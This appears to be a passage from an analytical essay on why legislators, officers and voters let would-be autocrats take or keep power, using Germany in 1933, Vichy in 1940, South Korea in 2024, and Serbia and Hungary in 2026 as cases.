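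This is again a coordination problem, but between two hostile camps. As in an assurance game, each camp would keep to the rules if it expected the other to, and both can break them because each has misjudged the other. Correcting that mistake is easier than changing people's politics. It can't work where a camp's fear of the other is justified, however, and a leader whose supporters vote for him out of fear has a strong incentive to keep them afraid.

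Actual violations by one side can start the same process. After Republicans in Texas redrew the state's electoral districts in their favour, voters in California approved a plan to do the same for the Democrats. Svolik notes that people strongly dislike this practice when pollsters ask about it directly. He sees some justification for retaliating, since it may teach the side that started it that it gains nothing by doing so. But retaliation in California reduces the representation of Republicans there, who had no part in the Texas redistricting.

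### Whether invented candidates predict real votes

People in these experiments lose nothing by abandoning a candidate, because the candidate is hypothetical. In the Turkish experiment, the AKP candidate's share of the two-party vote fell from 55% to 32% when he made an undemocratic proposal, such as firing government employees who had not voted for the party. In the real rerun election, the AKP's share fell by less than 5 points. Svolik estimates that, overall, voters punished undemocratic behavior about twice as much in his experiments as in the election results and surveys, but here the drop in the experiment was about five times as large.

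He gives several reasons for the difference. Respondents saw only two or three political facts about each candidate, so an undemocratic proposal stood out more than it would in a real campaign. The invented candidates also lacked Erdoğan's personal appeal and his record of economic growth. And more people say they will vote than actually do. He therefore uses the experiments mainly to show that violations lose candidates votes, and among which voters, and less to measure the size of the loss.

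The Montana result of 3.6 points is closer to its experimental counterpart, the 3.5 points in Graham and Svolik's realistic contests. The match may be partly luck, because they did not test an assault on a reporter.

Experiments can also make voters look less committed to democracy than they are. Most present one contest at a time, but a real American ballot has several. Huang, Lovett and Helmke found that people were less willing to trade democracy for their preferred party and policies when several races appeared on the ballot, and data from the 2022 midterm elections were consistent with this. Perhaps voters find it easier to reject one of their party's candidates if they can still vote for the others.

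### What stated support for democracy measures

More than 85% of Americans agree that democracy, whatever its problems, is better than any other form of government. When pollsters in Turkey asked voters to rate the importance of living in a democracy from 0 to 10, AKP voters averaged 8.5 and voters for the main opposition party 8.8. Svolik argued in the 2026 interview that with such questions "we are badly mismeasuring whether and how much people care about democracy". Unlike people who falsify their preferences, these respondents may mean what they say, but their answers don't show what they would give up for democracy.

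A survey from Argentina shows that stated support for democracy can be misleading. In March 1966, Gallup asked whether it would be good or bad to ban the Peronists, a popular movement that favoured workers and redistribution, from future elections. Educated people generally express the strongest support for democracy, yet the most educated Argentines objected least to the ban. They were also better off and had the most to lose from a Peronist victory. Three months later, the army seized power to suppress the left.

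Svolik still finds the usual survey questions about support for democracy somewhat informative, because people who answer "ten" punish undemocratic candidates more than people who answer "two". In about 20 countries, he has hardly ever found even a subgroup that rewards candidates for being undemocratic. The least committed voters are indifferent. Voters like these don't want a rising autocrat to dismantle democracy, but many of them will let him do it if the alternative is bad enough. High support for democracy in a survey therefore isn't evidence that a majority wants him gone.

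Opponents can therefore gain more by reducing how much voters must give up on policy to switch sides than by praising democracy. Svolik's example was Péter Magyar, Orbán's main challenger in Hungary, a conservative who had left Orbán's party and promised to be less corrupt and more democratic. In the polarized electorate of the earlier example, suppose the undemocratic leader stands at 8 and 10 of the 100 voters are between 7 and 8. His conduct loses him one voter against a challenger at 2, but it loses him those 10 against a challenger at 6, provided that voters on the left will also accept a conservative.

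The podcast's host objected that Israelis have many parties to choose from and have still kept Benjamin Netanyahu in office for many years. Svolik said he didn't follow Israeli politics closely enough to explain that case. But he pointed out that leaders who undermine democracy from within must first win elections, so they tend to be unusually good at winning them, and a challenger with similar policies may not have the same talent.

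## Why legislators, parties and officers give way

Unlike millions of voters, most of whom never meet, the members of a parliament, the leaders of a party and the commanders of an army are few enough to talk to each other directly and agree on a plan. If majorities failed mainly because they were scattered, these small groups should rarely fail. Yet the German parliament in 1933 and the French parliament in 1940 voted to create dictatorships when they could have refused. *Ruling Oneself Out*, by the sociologist Ivan Ermakoff, compares the two votes to find out why such collective abdications happen, in which a body with the legal power to stop a leader votes that power away.

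### The Reichstag on 23 March 1933

Adolf Hitler became chancellor of Germany on 30 January 1933, leading a coalition. On 21 March he submitted the Enabling Act, which would let his government make laws, including changes to the constitution, without parliament for four years. The bill needed a two-thirds majority, which the Nazis and their nationalist partners lacked. Nazi activists had attacked and threatened their opponents before and after the election of 5 March, and the communist deputies were in jail or in hiding. On the day of the vote, a Nazi crowd outside the opera house where parliament was meeting demanded full powers and threatened trouble if they were refused.

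The bill passed by 444 votes to 94, with all the votes against it coming from Social Democrats. Blocking it would have taken 180 of the 538 votes cast, 86 more than they had. The Catholic Centre Party and its Bavarian sister party together had 92 deputies, so they could have made up the difference only if nearly all of them had voted no. A Centre deputy who defied Hitler while her colleagues gave way would have put herself in danger without stopping the bill.

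Ermakoff's essay *Abdication and political collapse*, published on the website Politika, quotes what the Centre deputies told each other that day. In the morning Heinrich Brüning, a former chancellor, called the bill "the most monstrous thing that has ever been requested from a parliament". In the afternoon three deputies, including another former chancellor, Joseph Wirth, declared themselves against it. The party's chairman, Ludwig Kaas, told the meeting that nobody could take responsibility for an isolated vote and that "the vote needs to be depersonalized". No Centre deputy voted against the bill. A few days later one deputy, Friedrich Dessauer, wrote to Brüning that the decision had been among the hardest of his life.

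### The National Assembly at Vichy on 10 July 1940

In May and June 1940, Germany defeated France. Philippe Pétain, a marshal and hero of the First World War, became head of the government and signed an armistice. His deputy, Pierre Laval, wanted to replace the republic with an authoritarian regime, and called parliament to the town of Vichy to give Pétain the power to issue a new constitution.

*A Positive Effect of Political Dynasties* (Lacroix, Méon and Oosterlinck, 2019) describes how hard it was to organize opposition there. Two days before the vote, fewer than 300 members had arrived, many after exhausting journeys. They received the text of the bill only on 9 July. "There is no party anymore", one senator wrote to his daughter. General Maxime Weygand, the defence minister, had declared that the country must be cleaned of the people who had brought it to this point, and rumours of a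 military coup spread. On the day of the vote, military police surrounded the casino where parliament met, officially to protect it.

Of the 847 members, 669 took part. They approved the bill by 569 votes to 80, with 20 abstentions (some accounts give 570 votes in favour). They voted simultaneously, but the official journal published how each of them had voted. The opponents had written a declaration that the bill would inevitably end the republic. Ferrand (2019) recalled in *Commémoration du 10 juillet 1940*, a speech honouring them, that they were never allowed to read it out. Seven of the 80 later died for opposing fascism, two by assassination and five in deportation.

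Léon Blum, a former Socialist prime minister, had tried to rally his party's members against the plan. In his account, which the magazine Tablet quotes, they seemed willing at first, but "within a few hours, thoughts, words, and faces had become almost unrecognizable". He blamed fear, which he thought had spread from member to member.

### Coercion, miscalculation and shared ideology

Ermakoff considers fear an incomplete explanation for both votes. The Social Democrats were in more danger from the Nazis than the Centre was, yet every one of them who could attend voted no. They also still had something to lose, since some had considered abstaining in the hope of reaching a tolerable arrangement with the new government. So threats do not reliably produce submission, but they may still have been necessary, since the Centre might well have voted no without a Nazi crowd outside and communists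 in jail.

Many members later claimed they had not known what they were voting for. Oskar Farny, a Centre deputy, wrote after the war that nobody in 1933 could have imagined what sort of swindler Hitler was. But in February 1933 his colleague Eugen Bolz had publicly warned that the Nazis wanted a state that could do anything and in which the individual meant nothing. A confidential party memo in early March discussed what had happened to the Catholic party in Fascist Italy and mentioned rumours that the Centre would be next. In France, Laval told members openly that he wanted to align the country with "totalitarian states". Ermakoff thinks people tended to choose first and afterwards find a convenient misjudgement to justify the choice.

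The Centre's deputies agonized over the decision and wanted their votes to be anonymous. This is hard to explain if the party gave in because it had never been fully committed to parliamentary democracy, as some historians suggest. Shared ideology is also a poor general explanation of the French vote. The left had won the 1936 election that produced the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house, and some members who voted for the bill left the room in tears.

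The French case is more open to dispute. On 9 July only four members opposed the principle of revising the constitution, so almost all of them wanted change, though fewer wanted a dictatorship. The historian Wieviorka, in *Orphans of the Republic*, argues that most deputies made a considered decision to support Pétain, rather than voting without thinking out of ignorance or fear. If he is right, 1940 is partly a case of a majority getting what it wanted. But Lacroix and his co-authors point out that neither the defeat nor the armistice required France to change its form of government. It could have appointed a caretaker government, as they say Belgium and the Netherlands did.

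### Waiting for colleagues to give a cue

In Ermakoff's own explanation, a few members have firm views and will vote for them whatever happens. Most are undecided and want above all to end up on the same side as their colleagues. He calls this alignment, "the act of making oneself indistinguishable from others". Each undecided member looks to the group for guidance, but the group has no position yet because most of its members are doing the same.

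The outcome can then depend heavily on who speaks first. Suppose 92 deputies meet before a vote. Twelve will vote no and twelve will vote yes whatever happens, while the other 68 want to be on the larger side. If respected members open the meeting by speaking against the bill, and the 68 take this as the mood of the group, the vote is 80 to 12 against. If the opening speakers support the bill instead, the vote is 80 to 12 in favour. Observers could therefore infer little about the members' convictions from the result alone.

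Members can align in several ways. They may commit publicly one after another, each bringing in the next, as in Granovetter's riot. They may ask the colleagues around them what they intend to do. Failing that, they may guess how the whole group will react to something everybody has seen.

Silence from prominent members can discourage others from resisting. When members expect a few colleagues to lead any resistance and those colleagues say nothing, everyone notices and knows that the others have noticed too. Blum voted no at Vichy but didn't speak in the debate. The presidents of the two chambers had spoken of Pétain with reverence the day before. An undecided Socialist or Radical therefore had no public sign that a large vote against the bill was possible. In Berlin, the Social Democratic leader, Otto Wels, spoke against the Enabling Act, and his whole party voted with him.

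*Abdication and political collapse* describes the same process in a happier case. On the night of 4 August 1789, nobles in the French National Assembly at first reacted indignantly to a speech against feudal abuses. Hesitation followed until the duc du Châtelet announced that he was giving up his feudal rights. Other nobles, clergymen and representatives of towns then began to give up theirs. By half past two in the morning, they had abolished the legal order on which their privileges rested. "But what have we done, sirs?" one duke asked afterwards, laughing. Nobody had forced them that evening, although peasants were attacking castles in the provinces.

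*Non-action in times of catastrophe* (2019), a review of Ermakoff's book, compares the members' situation to an assurance game. The comparison fits members who wanted to resist if enough others would. It is a worse fit for those who mainly wanted to avoid standing out, because a unanimous surrender suited them as well as a unanimous refusal. A meeting helps willing resisters find each other, but it may only make it easier for members who fear standing out to surrender together, as Kaas's meeting did.

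Critics have questioned how much of this depends on the behaviour of colleagues. The sociologist Ari Adut stressed that members in 1940 widely expected retaliation, and that some may have seen a personal opportunity in the new regime. Ermakoff's reply, *Motives and Alignments* (2010), also took up objections about how far the theory reaches and how much it leaves undetermined. The theory's main weakness is that alignment explains well why a divided group votes almost as one, but less well why it votes yes rather than no. The explanations Ermakoff rejected help with the second question, because an undecided member with armed opponents outside will more readily take a colleague's silence as a sign of surrender than of quiet determination.

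The voting records from 1940 contain some evidence about who resists this pull. Lacroix and his co-authors looked at members from political families whose first politician was a defender of democracy. These members were 7.6 to 9.0 percentage points more likely than others to vote no, a large difference when only 12% of all voters did. They may have inherited stronger democratic values, or they may have cared more about their relatives' opinion than about that of the men in the room. Parliament had only 66 such members, including absentees, so they could not have changed the result.

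### Party leaders who expect to control an outsider

Resisting Hitler was dangerous by March 1933, but two months earlier politicians could have stopped him by not appointing him. In *How Democracies Die*, Levitsky and Ziblatt (2018) focus on this earlier stage, when established politicians act as gatekeepers who decide whom to nominate, appoint or accept as an ally. They argue that elites often let in an outsider because they expect to contain him. In a passage reproduced in the LitCharts study guide to the book, they blame this mistake on a mixture of "ambition, fear, and miscalculation", and give Hitler, Getúlio Vargas in Brazil, Alberto Fujimori in Peru and Hugo Chávez in Venezuela as examples.

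The Nazis had won a third of the vote in November 1932, and German conservatives could not form a stable majority. Franz von Papen, a conservative former chancellor, persuaded President Paul von Hindenburg to appoint Hitler chancellor. The conservatives kept most of the ministries, and Wilhelm Frick and Hermann Göring were the only other Nazis in the cabinet. Papen thought this would be enough to control Hitler. But Frick had the interior ministry, and Göring soon controlled the Prussian police. Less than eight weeks after his appointment, Hitler could legislate without parliament or the president.

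Miscalculation explains Papen's support for Hitler's appointment in January 1933 better than it explains the Centre Party's vote for the Enabling Act that March. Papen was guessing how Hitler would behave in office, but the Centre's deputies had watched him govern for seven weeks. The conservatives also had something to gain, since the alliance with Hitler brought them back into government.

Belgian politicians made the opposite choice. In 1936 the Rexists, a far-right movement under Léon Degrelle, took about a tenth of the seats in parliament, largely by winning over Catholic Party voters. The Catholics could have tried to win these voters back by allying with Degrelle. Instead, when he forced a by-election in Brussels in 1937, they joined the Liberals and the Socialists in supporting Prime Minister Paul van Zeeland as their joint candidate against him. Van Zeeland won about three-quarters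 of the vote, and the Rexists lost most of their seats in 1939.

In *Defending Democracy*, the political scientist Capoccia compares Belgium, Finland and Czechoslovakia, where democracy survived strong extremist challenges between the wars, with Italy and Germany, where it did not. He examines how politicians reacted, because other accounts had often attributed survival only to economic and cultural conditions. But conditions did differ. Belgian conservatives gave up less by shutting out a movement with a tenth of the seats than German conservatives would have by shutting out the largest party in parliament. Lists of failed alliances also leave out any outsiders who proved controllable, because nobody remembers them as would-be dictators.

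### Officers who want to be on the winning side

Army officers can stop a takeover without a vote by refusing to take part, but they have even less time than legislators to find out what their colleagues will do. For *Seizing Power*, the political scientist Singh studied 471 coup attempts around the world between 1950 and 2000 and interviewed participants for 300 hours, mainly about Ghana. He concluded that coups are coordination games, in which officers try to join the side they expect to win. They find it hard to tell whether a coup is succeeding, and choosing the wrong side is extremely dangerous, according to The Strategy Bridge's review of the book, *#Reviewing Seizing Power*.

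Suppose an officer loses 10 if he ends up on the losing side, whichever side that is, and dislikes the plotters enough that serving them costs him another 2. If q is his estimate of the chance that the coup will succeed, joining costs him 10(1 − q) + 2 on average, and resisting costs him 10q. He should join if

10q > 10(1 − q) + 2, which means q > 60%.

An officer who likes the plotters by the same amount should join once he thinks they have a 40% chance of winning. If most officers have such mild preferences, a message that raises everybody's estimate of that chance from 30% to 70% will bring nearly all of them over, including many who wish the coup had never begun. Only an officer who dislikes the plotters by 10 or more would resist even if he were certain they would win.

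Capturing the main broadcaster can produce such a change because it lets the plotters address every officer at once. It also makes the government look weak, because it couldn't defend its own television station. Singh found a strong correlation between a coup's success and the plotters' ability to appear in control and bound to win. Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first* notes that his argument draws on Chwe's work on common knowledge.

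Controlling state television is not enough to secure a coup if the broadcasts are unconvincing. In August 1991, hard-line Soviet officials took power in Moscow and controlled state television. At their press conference, the hands of their nominal leader, Gennady Yanayev, visibly shook. That evening's news also showed Boris Yeltsin, the president of Russia, defying them from the top of a tank. The troops did not storm his headquarters, and the coup collapsed within three days.

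Singh's correlation does not prove that broadcasts decide coups, because plotters who already have more officers behind them will find it easier to take the station. In *When Coups Win*, the economist Capozza adds that plotters act as soon as their prospects justify the risk of hanging. In his model, the success rate of about one-half therefore reflects how much risk plotters will accept, and reveals little about the governments they attack. He agrees that coups depend on coordination among an elite, but he counts only weapons, command and closeness to the centre of power towards the plotters' strength, and gives no weight to the size of a crowd.

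### Seoul on the night of 3 December 2024

South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, faced an opposition-controlled parliament. On the evening of 3 December 2024, he called 11 ministers to his office. Several later testified that he told them he had decided to impose martial law and did not invite discussion (Kim 2026, *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon*). They did not stop him. He announced martial law on television at 22:27 and ordered two generals to seize the National Assembly.

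South Korea's constitution requires a president to lift martial law if a majority of all 300 members of the National Assembly demand it. The opposition parties had 192 seats, so they could do this without persuading anyone from President Yoon's party. Their main leader, Lee Jae-myung, livestreamed his journey to the Assembly building and asked citizens to come. Some members climbed over the fence to get past the soldiers and police, while staff inside piled furniture against the doors. Thousands of people gathered outside. An opposition spokeswoman, Ahn Gwi-ryeong, grabbed a soldier's rifle on camera, and he did not fire.

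At about 1 a.m., all 190 members who had reached the chamber voted to end martial law. Eighteen of them belonged to Yoon's own party, whose leader, Han Dong-hoon, had quickly and publicly condemned the declaration. The soldiers withdrew, and the cabinet lifted martial law at 4:30 a.m., six hours after it began.

One of the generals, Kwak Jong-geun, later testified that Yoon had told him by phone to break down the doors and drag the members out, and that he had not passed on the order. Kwak was in legal trouble, so he had reason to present himself well. But the troops who got into the building moved slowly and did not shoot, which gave the members time to vote. The crowd could not have defeated special forces in a fight, but it made the orders much more unpleasant to carry out, and cameras were showing the whole country that the coup was not going well.

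This night differed from the votes in Berlin and Vichy in several ways. Yoon's opponents already had a majority, whereas the outcome in 1933 depended on wavering parties. Prominent politicians on both sides publicly opposed him within the first hour or so, while television and the internet kept working, so undecided members and officers did not have to guess where those politicians stood. The German vote followed weeks of Nazi violence and the French vote followed a lost war, but South Korea had been an ordinary democracy that afternoon. Yoon's breach was also sudden and obvious, unlike the small legal steps of most rising autocrats. A single case can't show which of these differences mattered most, and Yoon might have succeeded if his commanders had been more eager.

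Yoon's party was less impressive in the following days. Impeachment required 200 votes in a secret ballot. On 7 December the party organized a boycott, and the motion failed because only 195 members voted. The boycott largely removed the protection of the secret ballot, because any party member who stayed to vote was visibly breaking ranks. A week later the party still opposed impeachment but let its members vote. This time 204 members voted in favour and 85 against, so at least 12 of Yoon's party must have voted to impeach him. Similar splits also contributed to some recent election defeats of illiberal governments.

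The Constitutional Court unanimously removed Yoon from office in April 2025, and Lee won the early election that followed. On 9 July 2026 the Supreme Court upheld a seven-year prison sentence against Yoon for violating ministers' right to deliberate, falsifying and destroying the martial law proclamation, and using his security forces to resist arrest. He was then still appealing a life sentence for rebellion. Courts have also convicted the former head of military counterintelligence, Yeo In-hyung, of insurrection. These sentences give officers more reason not to join another such attempt, but only if they think it might fail.

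## What majorities that removed an autocrat did

Most elected leaders who erode democracy leave office before they establish authoritarian rule. Corrales and Stokes (2026), in *How Aspiring Autocrats Exit*, count 27 episodes of erosion in 22 countries since 1999. In 20 of them, the leader left without completing a turn to authoritarian rule, and in 15 of those 20, his successor stopped or reversed the erosion. By their count, only the presidents of Nicaragua and Venezuela built consolidated dictatorships. The leaders spent nine years in office on average, which still gave them plenty of time to do damage.

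Six rising autocrats lost elections, in Hungary, Poland, Brazil, the United States, Botswana and Zambia. Turnout surged in all six, and Corrales and Stokes find that such surges tend to help the opposition.

Another six left office because of term limits. A term limit makes coordination much easier because it fixes the date the leader must go, and citizens need not agree on whether he has done anything wrong. However, it does not remove his party. Andrés Manuel López Obrador of Mexico accepted his limit partly because his handpicked successor would take over. But successors can be unpredictable. After Rafael Correa left office in Ecuador in 2017, the next president, from the same party, restored much of what Correa had dismantled.

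A party may also force its leader out if it expects to lose votes because of him. The only clear case is South Africa, where the African National Congress forced President Jacob Zuma to resign in 2018. Impeachment rarely works. Corrales told Gultasli in *Prof. Corrales* that a leader's defenders can portray any removal other than by an election as cheating, and that Trump came out of both his first-term impeachments stronger. Impeachment did succeed against Peru's Pedro Castillo and South Korea's Yoon.

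### What counts as a recovery

A gloomier count comes from a V-Dem Institute policy brief of January 2025. Democracy broke down in 41 of the 49 episodes since 1994 in which a democracy became significantly less democratic and the outcome was known. This need not contradict Corrales and Stokes, because V-Dem records a breakdown as soon as a country no longer meets its standard for democracy, even if opposition parties can still compete. Hungary fell below that standard years before Orbán lost, so V-Dem records a breakdown there, while Corrales and Stokes count Orbán among the leaders who left before finishing.

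*When Autocratization is Reversed* (Nord, Angiolillo and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "democratic turnaround" for a decline in democracy that is closely followed by a recovery. The V-Dem brief finds that 54% of democratic breakdowns since 1994 ended this way. Speed seems to matter a great deal, because successful countries typically halted the decline within four to six years, about one electoral cycle. With the possible exception of Bolivia, no democracy had regained its earlier level after a decline of more than ten years.

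Bianchi, Cheeseman and Cyr (2025), in *The Myth of Democratic Resilience*, counted a recovery as enduring only if the country kept its restored level of democracy for at least five years. Before 1994, about 82% of recoveries met this standard. Since then, only those in Malawi and Mali have, and both countries stopped being democracies in the sixth year.

| Source | Cases | Test of success | Share that passed |
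|---|---|---|---|
| Corrales and Stokes | Episodes of erosion since 1999 | The leader left, and his successor stopped or reversed the erosion | 56% |
| V-Dem Institute | Finished episodes since 1994 | Democracy never broke down | 16% |
| V-Dem Institute | Breakdowns since 1994 | Democracy returned | 54% |
| Bianchi and colleagues | Returns to democracy since 1994 | Democracy kept its restored level for five years | About 10% |

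The last figure covers only countries that had already stopped being democracies. Poland and Brazil, which V-Dem says avoided a breakdown, may do better, though their new governments have also struggled. Polish voters removed the Law and Justice party in 2023, but a president allied with it could veto laws, and the Constitutional Tribunal, which the party had filled with loyalists, obstructed the new government's media reforms. A new government can remove such loyalists quickly by breaking the rules, which weakens the rules further, or follow the rules and leave them in place for years.

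Successors may also come to like the powers they inherit, which the Carnegie Endowment describes as inordinately strong. Hakainde Hichilema won Zambia's presidency in 2021 after his predecessor had jailed him on false charges. He decriminalized criticism of the president, but his government later prevented opposition parties from organizing. Nord and colleagues cite Zambia as a warning that recoveries can be fragile. The amount of earlier damage doesn't reliably predict what follows either. Watanabe, Inata and Kellam (2026), in *Patterns of Executive Removal and Its Consequences in Democratic Backsliding Countries*, point out that backsliding was worse in Ecuador under Correa than in Indonesia under Joko Widodo, yet only Ecuador's democracy rebounded.

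### Serbia from November 2024 to October 2026

Aleksandar Vučić, whose party had been in government since 2012, became prime minister of Serbia in 2014 and president in 2017. According to CIVICUS's *Serbia* (2026), public institutions came to serve the party, and public media became its mouthpiece. Serbs had protested repeatedly over destructive industrial projects, mass shootings and an attack on an opposition leader, but had not removed him from power.

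On 1 November 2024, a canopy collapsed at the railway station in Novi Sad, Serbia's second-largest city, and killed sixteen people. Builders had recently renovated the station under contracts the government kept secret, and many people suspected that corruption had led them to cut corners. Unlike a bribe demanded from one driver, the collapse could have harmed anyone who took a train, and protesters adopted the slogan "We are all under the canopy". The time of the collapse, 11:52, also became a focal point, when protesters would stop traffic for sixteen minutes, one for each victim.

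Serbian students began with vigils and went on to occupy their universities for months. Race Maksimovic and Popovic (2025), in *How Serbian Students Created the Largest Protest Movement in Decades*, describe how student assemblies met every night to propose and vote on tactics, and published their minutes and records of donations and spending. Since the movement had no visible leaders, the government could not stop it by arresting or discrediting a few people. The assemblies probably also reduced waiting and free riding. A student who had just voted for a blockade in a hall full of classmates knew that they had voted for it too and would notice if she stayed away.

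The movement kept the personal risks of taking part low. Many of its tactics were legal, such as walking slowly over pedestrian crossings. Law students and lawyers helped detained protesters, and some small businesses gave food and money to striking teachers who had lost their income. The protests continued even though the government responded with mass arrests, surveillance and salary cuts for professors, and gangs of ruling-party supporters attacked demonstrators.

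Many people in the countryside saw only television channels loyal to Vučić, which portrayed the protesters as foreign agents. Students therefore visited more than 400 towns and settlements in a campaign called "a student in every village", and asked people what mattered most to them. The students went into the ruling party's strongholds, where opponents of the government had most reason to think they were alone.

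More than 300,000 people gathered in Belgrade on 15 March 2025, probably the largest protest in Serbian history. After that, hardly anyone could doubt that opposition was widespread. The government had already released some documents about the renovation and charged some officials, and the prime minister had resigned, but the government made no further concessions after the rally. In *Yes, Protest Still Works. Serbia Just Proved It*, Popovic (2026) considers this the real turning point, because the students learned that a huge crowd could get attention without getting results.

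In the summer of 2025, Race Maksimovic and Popovic thought fear of what might follow Vučić had become a greater obstacle than repression. The students had refused to offer a political alternative, which protected their reputation but left people wondering who would govern. Large companies stayed silent, partly for fear of retaliation and partly because they wanted stability. The students then decided to contest an election. They vetted 250 candidates, one for each seat in parliament, and chose a cardiologist to head the list, followed by professors, farmers and actors but no career politicians. The list showed voters who could replace the government without requiring them to trust the old opposition parties.

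The Student List also solved the problem of a divided opposition. Eighteen lists competed, but according to Xinhua's *Serbia releases preliminary results of parliamentary election* (2026), only the Student List and Vučić's list passed the 3% threshold, apart from national minority lists, which are exempt. To make fraud harder, the students recruited more than 35,000 poll watchers and mobile team members, about four for every polling station.

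Vučić agreed to lead his party's list, called an early election and resigned as president four weeks before it. On 25 October 2026, the Student List won about 53% of the vote and his list 39%. He had conceded by half past nine that night. Xinhua's *Serbia's student-led list wins parliamentary election with 140 seats* (2026) reported a final count of 140 of the 250 seats for the students and 103 for Vučić, on a turnout of 68.8%. Voting in secret is much easier than marching, and nearly eight times as many people voted for the Student List as attended the great rally in Belgrade.

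A month later, the handover of government was still unsettled, according to EconoTimes' *Serbia's Student Movement Wins 140 Seats in National Election* (2026), and a presidential election was due on 27 December. Popovic's account also needs some caution. He helped to overthrow Milošević in 2000 and founded an organisation that trains protest movements, so he naturally credits strategy and organisation, and he wrote within days of the victory. Someone else might give more weight to the sixteen deaths, fourteen years of the same government, or Vučić's timing of the election.

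### Hungary in April 2026

Orbán lost power in Hungary six months earlier, after sixteen years in office. Turnout surged there too, but the electoral system also made it important that opposition voters had one main challenger, Péter Magyar.

Hungary elects 106 of its 199 members of parliament in single-member districts. Fidesz abolished the second round of voting, so whoever comes first in a district wins, even without a majority. A Fidesz candidate with 45% of the vote beats two opponents with 30% and 25%, but would lose if the other 55% voted for a single opponent. The rules for the remaining seats also favour the largest party, because surplus votes from the districts it wins count towards its national list. Fidesz designed this system when it was the largest party and its opponents were divided. In 2026 Magyar's Tisza was the largest party, and the same rules worked in its favour.

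Uniting behind a single challenger is not enough to win. Six Hungarian opposition parties ran joint candidates in 2022, and Fidesz beat them with 54% of the vote. Orbán's voters could switch more easily to Magyar, a conservative, than to that alliance, which included the left.

The V-Dem brief, written before these elections, called it "close to impossible" for democracy to return to its former level after ten years of decline. Voters in Hungary and Serbia have since removed leaders who had governed for more than ten years, but it is too early to tell whether democracy in either country will recover that far.

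### Crowd size and the 3.5% figure

Popovic's view that numbers are not enough conflicts with a popular reading of research by the political scientist Erica Chenoweth. In *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compared 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns from 1900 to 2006 that aimed to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or win independence for a territory. About 53% of the nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with 26% of the violent ones. The main reason they gave was that far more people are able and willing to join a nonviolent campaign. A large and varied crowd is also more likely to include relatives and friends of the soldiers and officials the ruler depends on.

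Chenoweth later noticed that no campaign in the data had failed when at least 3.5% of the population actively took part at its peak. Activists turned this into a rule. Chenoweth has since named two exceptions, an uprising in Brunei in 1962 with about 4% of the population and one that began in Bahrain in 2011 with about 6%. Many campaigns also succeeded with fewer people. Past organizers were not aiming for 3.5%, so a turnout of that size was a sign of much wider support. A movement that aims for that number may reach it without having such wide support.

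In Serbia, 3.5% of the population is about 230,000 people. The Belgrade rally was larger than that, yet Vučić stayed in power for another nineteen months. Chenoweth and Stephan counted a campaign as successful only if it achieved its goal within about a year of its peak, so they would have counted the protests alone as a failure.

Nonviolent campaigns in general have become less successful. According to figures from Chenoweth that Popovic cites, their success rate fell from 65% in the 1990s to less than 34% in the 2010s, while participation halved. Chenoweth suggested several reasons, including that movements rely too much on demonstrations and too little on strikes, and that online organizing brings people out quickly without building lasting groups. However, most of these campaigns faced established dictatorships or foreign rulers. An opposition that can still win an election can use its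 numbers in a way that most of these campaigns could not.

### Economic grievance and the balance of power

*Post-illiberal Transitions* (Enyedi, 2026) surveys governments hostile to liberal democracy that have fallen since 2015. It finds that splits within the ruling elite, which earlier theories of regime change treated as central, played only a minor part. Enyedi argues that today's illiberal governments are fairly cohesive, and that neither they nor their opponents are inclined to negotiate. Public mobilization and economic discontent mattered more than elite splits, although neither guaranteed a change of government. He found no strategy that works everywhere, but oppositions tended to do well when they blamed economic problems on corruption and arbitrary rule.

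Magyar's break with Fidesz is not strong evidence against Enyedi, because few other prominent people left with him, and he mattered because he attracted voters, not because Orbán's government collapsed. Corrales agrees with Enyedi about corruption. Leaders often say they are concentrating power to clean up the state, yet corruption usually grows once they have weakened the institutions that would expose it. An opposition can therefore attack the leader on his own issue and appeal to both left and right, which is harder to do by defending the constitutional court.

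In ECPS's *To Halt Democratic Backsliding, Protests Must Change the Balance of Power* (2026), Saskia Brechenmacher of the Carnegie Endowment emphasizes that protest can shift power by bringing in citizens who had taken no part in politics, strengthening allies inside institutions, and eroding support for the ruling coalition. "Protest is not just about numbers but about whom you’re mobilizing," she says.

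Suppose that 60 of every 100 adults vote and the leader wins by 33 to 27. Three of his supporters could create a tie by switching sides. Ten new voters could also create a tie, but only if eight chose the opposition and two chose the leader. If new voters split evenly, no increase in turnout would close the gap. A demonstration that attracts only people who already vote against him adds no votes to the opposition's total.

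In Serbia, turnout rose from about 59% in December 2023 to 69% in 2026, an increase of some 620,000 voters. Vučić's list fell from about 1.8 million votes to about 1.7 million. His Socialist coalition partners had won another 250,000 on a separate list in 2023, so his camp lost support, but by less than the rise in turnout. This suggests that the students won mainly by bringing out new voters and uniting existing opponents. The totals don't prove this, because some of his supporters may have switched sides and been replaced by new ones, as happened to Erdoğan's party in the Istanbul rerun.

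Brechenmacher contrasts Serbia with Georgia. Georgians began nightly protests in November 2024, the same month the Serbian students began theirs, after the Georgian government suspended talks on joining the European Union. The ruling party, Georgian Dream, withstood the protests. Much of the opposition boycotted the local elections of October 2025, whereas the Serbian students put their effort into an election. Corrales likewise advises against boycotts, because leaders often benefit from convincing their opponents that voting is pointless. But the Serbian and Georgian governments may also have differed in how far they would go to keep power, so the contrast does not prove that a different strategy would have worked in Georgia.

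Enyedi and Brechenmacher disagree less than it may seem. Economic discontent can make people willing to abandon a leader, while a movement gives them something to join and someone to vote for. In Serbia, organisation helps explain why people removed Vučić in 2026 and not after earlier waves of protest, and discontent helps explain why so many strangers opened their doors to the students.

### Movements that failed, and the danger of studying winners

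Mass protest has often failed to produce democracy. *A New Day for Democracy* (Diamond, 2026) lists movements from the past two decades in Burma, Iran, Tunisia, Egypt, Turkey, Zimbabwe and Ukraine. Of these, only Ukraine's in 2014 and, briefly, Tunisia's led to a democratic transition.

In Egypt, President Hosni Mubarak resigned in February 2011 after eighteen days of protest, and a military council took over. Mohamed Morsi of the Muslim Brotherhood won the presidency in 2012, and that November he barred the courts from reviewing his decrees. Huge crowds demanded that he leave in June 2013. The army then overthrew him, and its commander, Abdel Fattah el-Sisi, built a harsher dictatorship than Mubarak's. Many Egyptians had twice agreed on whom to remove, but they never agreed on who should govern or how to keep the army out of power. Protesters in Madagascar drove their president into exile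 in 2025, and a colonel took his place. One activist said afterwards that "we had no program, no government ready, no consensus figure".

Protests can also strengthen a leader by giving him an excuse for repression, especially if they turn violent. According to the V-Dem brief, irregular attempts to remove a leader are the most likely to end in a breakdown of democracy, as the 2002 coup in Venezuela suggests.

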